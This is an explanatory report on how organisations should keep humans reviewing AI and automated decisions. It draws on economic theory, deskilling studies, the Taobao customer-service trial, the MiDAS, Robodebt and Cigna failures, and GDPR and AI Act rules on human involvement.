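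The fifth job is to decide what the AI may do. At Taobao, somebody had to choose which chats the AI could take and write the decision trees of standard responses that both the AI and the workers followed. This work continues after launch. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often discover what they want only by watching a system act. Its example is a manager who doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

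### How far one expert can reach

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, by the economist Luis Garicano (2000), explains why organisations divide work this way. In its theory, it is hard to find the person who knows how to solve a given problem, so a firm has its ordinary workers learn the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his own job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

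How much work one specialist can support depends on the share of cases that come up to her and the time each one takes:

cases covered = working time / (share passed up × time per case)

In the invoice example, the AI passes up 20% of the day's 500 invoices.

| What people review | Minutes per case | People needed | Invoices covered by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 invoices | 6 | 6.25 | 80 |
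| 100 exceptions of average difficulty | 6 | 1.25 | 400 |
| 100 exceptions that are harder than average | 15 | 3.1 | 160 |

If exceptions take 15 minutes each, automating 80% of the invoices saves half of the labour. Invoices took six minutes on average, so if the uncertain ones take 15, the other 400 take only 3.75 minutes each, which adds up to half of the total time. A supplier who quotes an 80% automation rate is therefore not promising to cut review work by 80%.

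Harder exceptions also change the earlier routing calculation. Each review of an uncertain invoice now costs $10, so reviewing the 2,000 uncertain invoices a month gains the company $24,800 instead of $36,800. That is still $8,800 more than the $16,000 gained from reviewing every invoice, but the advantage was previously $20,800. If a better AI halved the number of exceptions, and the remaining ones took 25 minutes each, the company would still need 2.6 people.

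Garicano's theory fits AI imperfectly in one respect, because it assumes that workers who cannot solve a problem realise this and ask for help. When the invoice AI makes a confident error, it does not refer the case to its human specialists, so they never see it.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of work on the theory, reports that early empirical studies had confirmed many of the theory's main implications. Those studies looked at hierarchies of people.

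### Who gains when AI joins the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to Garicano's model. In this version, people differ in how much they know, every copy of the AI knows the same amount, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time. The results depend on how much the AI knows and whether it can work alone.

| Type of AI | What happens to people's work | Who gains |
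|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as the workers | The best experts move to supporting AI, and some workers become problem-solvers | The most knowledgeable; the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works alone, knows as much as the problem-solvers | The weakest problem-solvers return to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable |
| Only gives advice | People keep the routine work and get help from AI | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

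At the invoice company in the first row, the best accountants spend their time on the AI's exceptions, so they do more of the work where they are most valuable. Clerks who still do routine work compete with the AI and have to take their questions to less experienced colleagues. Total output is higher when AI can work alone than when it only advises, so a rule that limited AI to advice would spread the gains more evenly but make them smaller.

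The model also helps explain why studies of AI at work disagree about who benefits. Experiments in which AI advises people often find that the least skilled gain most, while some other research finds that AI complements skilled workers and replaces the less skilled. Ide and Talamàs match the first finding to AI that only advises and the second to AI that works alone.

All of this assumes that knowledge runs along one scale, so that whoever knows more can solve every problem that someone who knows less can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption and gives each problem two dimensions. A person and an AI can then each solve problems that the other can't, and together they can solve some that neither could alone. For example, an accountant may know that a supplier always rounds up its freight charges, while the AI can read an invoice in Hungarian. In that case, passing problems up is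 still useful even when the AI knows more than the accountant about most subjects.

Ide and Talamàs take people's knowledge as given. A company also has to consider how its experts acquired their knowledge and whether they will keep it.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate everything they can, then leave those same people "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they couldn't automate. Operators do almost nothing while the plant is running normally. They take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

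Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may handle it like a beginner when they have to take over. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. It also develops mainly through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. Some operators seem to have noticed the problem. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

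Her argument applies most strongly where people rarely have to step in. She conceded that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

Invoice exceptions arrive all day, so the company's staff are more like the busy operators. At 15 minutes a case, an exception handler reviews 32 invoices a day, of which two or three are wrong. A reviewer under the old arrangement saw 80 a day, of which only one or two were wrong. The exception handler therefore gets more practice with errors, but only with the kinds that make the AI uncertain. She also loses the steady supply of ordinary invoices that taught her what a normal one looks like, and she needs that knowledge to check totals or spot duplicates.

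### Do people lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to point out growths on the screen in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined at random whether the AI was on. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

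Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and there was still a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The main comparison is between the periods before and after the AI arrived, and random assignment began only after it arrived, so other changes between the two periods could explain this result. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been different, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the doctors hurried because they had no data on how long the doctors spent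 looking. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it before, although that difference could be due to chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites another objection from the published debate: the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion* searched the medical literature for direct evidence of lost skills and found only this colonoscopy study.

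*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in Norway, in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a different measure from the one used in the Polish study.

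| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The results don't rule out a small lasting loss of skill, but they probably do rule out one as large as the Polish study suggested.

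Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to help and looked less carefully without it. That habit could fade once the AI is gone, but a lost skill would take time to rebuild. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. Some doctors in the trial found the AI's sound signal disturbing.

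The Polish situation is the relevant one for companies, because their staff will keep working beside the AI. If the Polish result is a change of habit, it matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and the remedy is to get people to look harder rather than to retrain them.

### How juniors learn when the routine cases vanish

Someone who never learned a skill is harder to help than someone whose skill has faded. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill that a person once had. It calls this the most visible of the harms it discusses, because people start to do worse on tests they used to pass. Deskilling is also the simplest to treat in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. A junior clerk who has only ever worked with AI has no earlier score for comparison, so the missing skill is harder to notice.

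Short experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them. *Brainrot* (2026) describes one by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, particularly if they had used the assistant passively. They also did not finish significantly faster.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles, first with AI help and then without it. When asking for help cost less, people asked more, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Weaker solvers probably ask for more help, which would explain part of the difference. But later performance depended less on how often people had asked than on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves.

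The Norwegian trainees are a counterexample, because they found more polyps with the AI and did no worse without it afterwards. They still had to guide the camera and examine the bowel themselves, so they kept practising those skills. However, they were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Some also did very few examinations in the final phase.

There is less evidence from offices, and it is mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks in which junior analysts had less and less contact with senior partners because AI had taken over tasks the juniors used to help with. They also cite a 2022 survey of merger lawyers in which AI's help with document review had freed juniors to do more legal analysis and spend more time with clients. The effect on juniors may depend on whether someone gives them better work when AI takes over the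 routine work.

In the invoice example, there are also fewer places for juniors, since the team shrinks from at least seven people to four. New clerks used to learn by processing invoices that somebody had to process anyway, so training them cost little. Now that the AI would do that work, having a new clerk process invoices from scratch for a month costs the company about $6,400 in wages for work it doesn't need. That is a modest price for a competent exception handler, but it now appears in the budget as training, where a manager can cut it.

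### Does a queue of hard cases wear people out?

Many people who write about customer service think that automating the easy questions makes the job harder on staff. An article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks argues, without giving data, that easy questions used to give call-centre staff a rest and some satisfaction, and that staff burn out when a chatbot takes over those questions.

In the Taobao experiment in August 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise the AI agent for 17 days, while the others handled all their chats themselves. The AI was allowed to take only standard questions, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Wang and colleagues matched each chat the AI took to a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish.

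| What happened in the AI's chat | Chats | Change in length | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could not solve the problem; person took over | 4,879 | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration; person took over | 954 | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Person took over before the algorithm reacted | 1,362 | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
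| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When a problem was too hard for the AI, workers took over the chat with no clear loss of quality, although it took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find information or offer solutions, though their messages showed as much empathy as in other chats.

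Wang and colleagues think workers gave up because these chats seemed beyond saving. Pay may have contributed, since Alibaba paid per chat and a long argument with an angry customer earned no more than a quick answer. The low ratings are harder to interpret, because customers also marked the AI down when nobody took over, and chats selected for frustration will include unhappy customers whoever answers them.

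None of this measures exhaustion, and 17 days would be too short to see much of it. The experiment also left more than nine-tenths of each worker's chats unchanged, so nobody faced a queue of only hard cases. In the short run, losing a few easy chats helped the workers who supervised the AI do slightly better on the chats it could not take. Their ratings rose by 0.09 points compared with the other workers' and the chats became 1.8% shorter, apparently because supervisors had more attention to spare and switched between customers less often.

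Difficulty may not be the main source of strain in such jobs. Bainbridge cites a preliminary 1979 study of control-room operators by Ekkers and colleagues, in which complex processes were associated with low stress and good health, as long as operators had clear information and the process was easy to control. Varied activities were associated with a greater sense of achievement. These correlations come from a different kind of work, but they fit the Taobao results, in which people coped with difficult problems and withdrew from ones they could no longer influence.

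If so, a company should worry more about how late exceptions reach workers than about how hard they are. Chats that workers chose to take over went better than those the algorithm passed on after detecting frustration, probably because the workers stepped in earlier. Likewise, an accounts clerk can settle a disputed invoice more easily in the first week than after the supplier has sent three reminders and stopped deliveries.

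### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The invoice company has time for this, because it needs at least four people to do 3.1 people's work and so already pays for about seven spare hours a day. If each of the four spent half an hour on ordinary invoices, together they would review 32 a day, more than double the 15 that the auditor samples. If the company picks these invoices at random, the practice also serves as the audit. It should then make the first 15 reviews compulsory, because staff will want to skip them on busy days.

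Rotating workers between jobs is a related remedy with a trade-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers who only supervised AI might notice trouble earlier and step in more willingly. But they could also lose touch with customers' problems, and would face a steady stream of people the AI had already annoyed. Workers who mix supervision with ordinary chats avoid this, and in the experiment they served their other customers better. Nobody has tested the two arrangements against each other.

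Simulation suits events that are too rare to learn from on the job. The invoice company could have staff work through old cases of fraud mixed with genuine invoices, and tell them at once which they got right. This would give them feedback they seldom get in their daily work. Bainbridge thought even a primitive simulator could teach the basics of a process, but she pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Training should therefore teach people to investigate unfamiliar problems as well as recognise known ones.

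AI can also prepare the evidence for a decision by gathering the order, the delivery record and the payment history. If this cut the time spent on each exception from 15 minutes to eight, the company would need 1.7 people instead of 3.1. But Bainbridge warned that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent", and the logic-puzzle experiment suggests that people learn from the reasoning they do for themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect on skill depends on how people use an assistant. It notes that assistants which withhold answers can prevent the loss of performance, although earlier research had not shown that people learn more with them than without AI.

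The company could therefore have the AI collect the documents but leave out its verdict. When Agarwal and colleagues tried this in fact-checking, accuracy barely fell. The clerk should still be able to search the records herself, because an AI that fails to flag a re-sent bill may also leave the earlier payment out of the file.

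## What has happened where human review was cut or reduced to a formality?

The best-documented failures come from governments, because courts and public inquiries made them disclose how their systems worked. People were harmed because the decision rule was wrong, nobody effectively checked the decisions, or those affected had no workable way to appeal. In some cases, more than one of these faults was present.

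### Two systems that averaged people's wages

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of benefit fraud and set their penalties. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) explains that the agency was under financial pressure. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Consultants told the agency that its staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh, and advised it to change that culture.

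MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the system spread it evenly over the 13 weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record her as earning $500 in every week, so she would seem to have hidden wages while claiming benefits.

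The system then sent her a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it classed her as having deliberately lied. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result even if she also said that she had made an honest mistake. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*, described the software as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It could not judge intent and only followed decision rules that the agency called "logic trees".

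The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and charged her a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire in her online account. When people did not pay, MiDAS started the process of taking their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It began in 2015 and was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. Previously, when someone's reported income didn't match their tax records, officials looked into it, for example by asking the employer. Robodebt instead averaged the person's income over the year and left them to prove that the resulting debt was wrong. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

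Robodebt also ran on fixed rules. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission, a public inquiry, as calling the scheme "a system of business rules" that could not go beyond its defined actions. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it will be wrong for people with irregular earnings. An AI system may have no formula to read, so a company is more likely to find a similar fault only by checking the system's decisions against other evidence.

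### What Michigan's investigators caught

Michigan later re-examined its fraud findings, so MiDAS is a rare case with error rates for both fully automated decisions and decisions with some human involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases that claimants had not appealed.

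| How the agency reached its finding | Cases | Findings later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had not intended to commit fraud but had still been overpaid.

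The table suggests that investigators prevented many wrong findings. However, the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have received easier cases. Their error rate was also far too high to justify accusing people of fraud.

One reason is that they applied the same rules as the computer. Partway through the review, the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with some human involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of these reversals, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 15%, staff contacted the claimant and obtained new information. An investigator who followed the logic trees carefully would have missed both kinds of error.

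Human involvement could also be very slight. For another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an employee opened three fraud cases and MiDAS decided them. The records show status changes seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., marked "batch", which meant that MiDAS had made them automatically. An agency witness who reviewed the file nevertheless said that an examiner had made the decisions. A company that wants to know later who decided a case therefore needs records that distinguish opening a case from deciding it.

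A small spot-check would have exposed the problem if the auditor had checked the findings against the evidence. Because 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 errors. But an auditor who only reapplied the logic trees would have confirmed all 20 findings.

### Doctors who approved denials in batches

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to pick out claims where the diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for the procedure. A doctor formally approved each decision, but could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents obtained by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

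The doctors signed denials in batches, so the 1.2 seconds per claim is an average, not the time anyone spent looking at each one. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. At the average rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Reviewing each for six minutes, as in the invoice example, would have taken 30,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 94 doctors over the two months.

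Matching procedures with a list of diagnoses needs only a fixed rule, although PBS, the American public broadcaster, described the system as artificial intelligence. An AI system could produce the same kind of approval screen, and a doctor's click on it would be no better a check.

Patients brought a class action in California in 2023, accusing Cigna of failing to review their claims thoroughly and fairly. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna had wrongly denied the claims. Cigna says it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, and it called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

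Cigna's defence is reasonable when a health plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, because a doctor who reads the whole file will usually reach the same answer as the list. But the doctor's approval then adds nothing, and the company should describe the decision as automated. In other cases, the file may contain a second diagnosis that justifies the test, which a doctor who never opens the file will miss.

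The reports are strong evidence that the doctors' review had become a formality, but they do not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong or how much harm this did. Michigan could estimate its errors only because it went back and examined the cases.

### Appeals that came too late or changed nothing

Appeals may not catch the errors that an organisation's own staff miss. In Michigan, claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many did not learn that the agency had accused them of fraud until the deadline had passed. The agency sent Mendyk's notices to her old address, and Teddy Broe's to an online account that he had stopped checking because he no longer received benefits. Only 4,955 fraud findings from the MiDAS period, about one in 14, were resolved on appeal.

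Even people who appealed on time could lose money while they waited. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not declare its decision void until that September. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) records that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had concealed nothing.

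Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected the Robodebt scheme's use of income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt royal commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A person who won such a case might have her own debt cancelled, but the government kept using the method on everyone else. An appeals process can correct a faulty rule only if someone checks which other decisions depended on it and has the power to stop them.

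A low appeal rate is also poor evidence that decisions are right. American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. Some customers who didn't appeal presumably agreed with the insurer, while others did not know how to appeal or thought it was not worth the trouble. An insurer that measured its errors by successful appeals would miss any error in the other 99.8% of denials.

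### How long the governments took to stop

Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself after 22 months, following public criticism and legal challenges. The agency has said that only trained staff have made these decisions since then. Staff can also make mistakes, and people still needed a way to appeal. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. That figure is not an error rate for the staff, because the appeals covered more than fraud and people often presented new facts at the hearing.

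Repairing the damage took much longer. By the time the agency finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017, it had reversed 43,928 findings and was refunding $20.8 million, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). In January 2024, more than ten years after the system began, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr writes that some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, which a refund could not undo.

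Australia's government continued Robodebt for about three years after heavy public criticism began. In November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts on income averaging alone, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them and the settlement was A$1.2 billion, according to the news agency AAP. These sums overlap, so adding them would overstate the cost.

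The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government later created thousands of permanent public-service jobs, which one minister described as putting the "human" back into human services.

Three years of criticism led to no change, which suggests that a lack of information was not the main problem. An accounts department can have the same problem if its auditor reports an error but cannot stop the payments. The company should therefore decide in advance who can halt the AI and what evidence would require them to.

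### Companies that brought people back

The best-known reversals in business involve AI systems that answered customers. Companies removed people who did this work and so lost the chance to notice a bad answer before the customer did.

The Swedish payments company Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI, and boasted that the technology had let it cut over a thousand jobs. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the strategy had lowered quality and Klarna was recruiting people again, according to Fortune (2025). He wanted every customer to be able to reach a person. Klarna began a trial of remote workers who could log in when needed, and hoped they would eventually replace its outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

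Klarna had never relied on AI alone. Several thousand human agents still worked for it through other companies, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. Siemiatkowski gave no figures on wrong answers or repeat complaints, so it is hard to tell whether the AI made serious mistakes or customers simply disliked talking to it. Klarna's experience is good evidence that a company can cut too far by its own standards, but it is of little use in judging how much human service another company needs.

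Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In mid-2025 it planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were rising and took the case to the workplace tribunal (People Matters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*). About a month after the plan became public, the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. It said it had not properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant (HRD, *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*).

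Even the bank's own figure was weak support for the cuts. The 2,000 calls a week come to about nine a day for each of the 45 people, which would fill a working day only if the average call lasted around 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons, but the number of calls a bot handles does not show how much work remains, particularly if the bot takes the short calls and leaves people with the long ones.

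Klarna and Commonwealth Bank also had stronger reasons than the two governments to respond quickly. Klarna's customers could use another company, and the bank's staff had a union that could challenge its figures. Michigan's claimants could not get unemployment benefits anywhere else, and many did not know they needed to complain.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon may have gone further by adding a new check. In March 2026 its shopping site suffered several serious outages, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors in recent incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also said the company had not yet fully established safeguards for some new uses of generative AI.

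The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing an internal email seen by the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such approval was required and that the meeting was a regular weekly one. According to Amazon's account in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the only incident it linked to AI involved an engineer who had acted on inaccurate advice.

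The outages are therefore weak evidence that Amazon had removed too much review. The public accounts do not show what people used to check, or whether a senior engineer would have spotted the faults. If Amazon did introduce the rule, it would also have created a queue, since senior engineers would have to read changes from everyone below them. A narrower rule could cover only changes that might take down a large part of the site, whether or not AI helped write them.

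### Where less review did no measurable harm

The Swedish breast-screening trial is the best documented case of an organisation reducing human review without an apparent rise in errors. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes, but the share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise either.

Unlike the two governments, the trial's organisers compared the new method with the old one and then looked for errors that both had missed. The software company had no such independent measure.

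Comparable evidence from payments or insurance claims is scarce. A company that safely stops reviewing small invoices has little reason to publish its error rate, and nobody will sue it or hold an inquiry. News reports and court records therefore contain many more failures than successes. They also leave out failures that nobody discovered, such as duplicate payments. The Michigan, Robodebt and Cigna cases help explain how harm arises, but they cannot show how often it happens when an organisation cuts human review.

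For its own accounts department, a company would get a better estimate from a small randomised trial than from any number of published cases.

### What speed targets reward

An organisation can unintentionally reduce review to a formality by measuring how much work its staff complete and not how well they judge it. MiDAS was doing well by some measures. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, which MIRS News Service links to the system. A manager who looked only at the money coming in would have had no reason to suspect that most of the findings were wrong.

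Siemiatkowski gave a similar explanation for Klarna's mistake, telling Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" when the company organised its customer service, according to CX Dive. A company can immediately count the wages it saves, but customers may take months to leave because of bad service, and few will explain why.

Targets for individual reviewers can have the same effect. Debby Day, a doctor who used to work for Cigna, told reporters in 2024 that her managers tracked how quickly doctors closed cases, and that denying claims was the easiest way to keep up. Cigna disputes her account and said it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. Her account concerns one workplace, but it resembles what happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where management asked for twice as many changes and reviewers responded by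 approving more of them without comment.

Reviewers under pressure to work faster tend to make whichever decision takes the least effort. At Cigna, a doctor could deny a claim with a click but would have had to open the file to approve it. In an accounts department, approval is usually quicker, because a reviewer who rejects an invoice has to ring the supplier and explain the problem.

The design of the process can widen this gap. Michigan's consultants recommended that an examiner review every decision the system proposed, which would have been safer than what the agency built. But they also suggested requiring a manager's approval only when an examiner disagreed with the system. That would have made disagreeing more work and encouraged examiners with long queues to agree.

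Suppose the invoice company ranks its exception handlers by cases per hour. They spend six minutes on each uncertain invoice, and 8% of these invoices are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors rejects 5.6 of every 100 invoices. If each rejection takes another 20 minutes, she averages 8.4 invoices an hour, while a colleague who approves everything averages ten. She therefore ranks below the colleague, although her rejections save the company $2,240 per 100 invoices and cost it about $75 in extra time.

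The company could leave the time spent on rejections out of the ranking, or drop the ranking and count how many planted errors each reviewer catches. It should also watch for reviewers whose rejection rate falls as their speed rises. That could mean the AI has improved, but if it happens to only one of the reviewers sharing a queue, she has probably stopped checking the work.

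## Where does the law require a person, and who answers for an unreviewed decision?

A company can decide how many invoices its staff review by weighing the cost of review against the losses it prevents. It has less freedom with decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or dismissing an employee, because some laws require human involvement however accurate the AI is. Depending on the law, a person may have to decide each case, be able to step in, or review the case if someone objects. None of these laws allows a second AI to take that person's place.

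### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, she has the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision.

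Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve" on everything. The clerk's involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and she needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Cigna's batches of denials would have failed that test.

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the lender alone would have had to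 answer under Article 22 for a score that only SCHUFA could explain.

The judgment does not set a threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, which suggests that a company can check how often its staff depart from the AI's recommendation. A low figure does not prove rubber-stamping, because staff should rarely overrule an AI that is rarely wrong. But a company with no example of a person changing the outcome will struggle to show that its staff make the decisions.

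Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Automation could then count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have been reluctant too. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions (Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European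 Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing wording applies until the two sides agree.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's reliability or performance. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

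A British company can now automate most of its significant decisions without needing one of the EU's three exceptions. It has to tell people about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For an ordinary loan, the test now determines whether an applicant gets these safeguards, rather than whether the lender may automate the decision.

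How many decisions get human review depends largely on how often people use their right to ask for it. If a lender refuses 2,000 applicants a month, and they request a review as rarely as American insurance customers appeal, about 0.2% of the time, a person will look at four of the refusals.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or inform decisions about promoting and dismissing staff. Article 14 requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with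 the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

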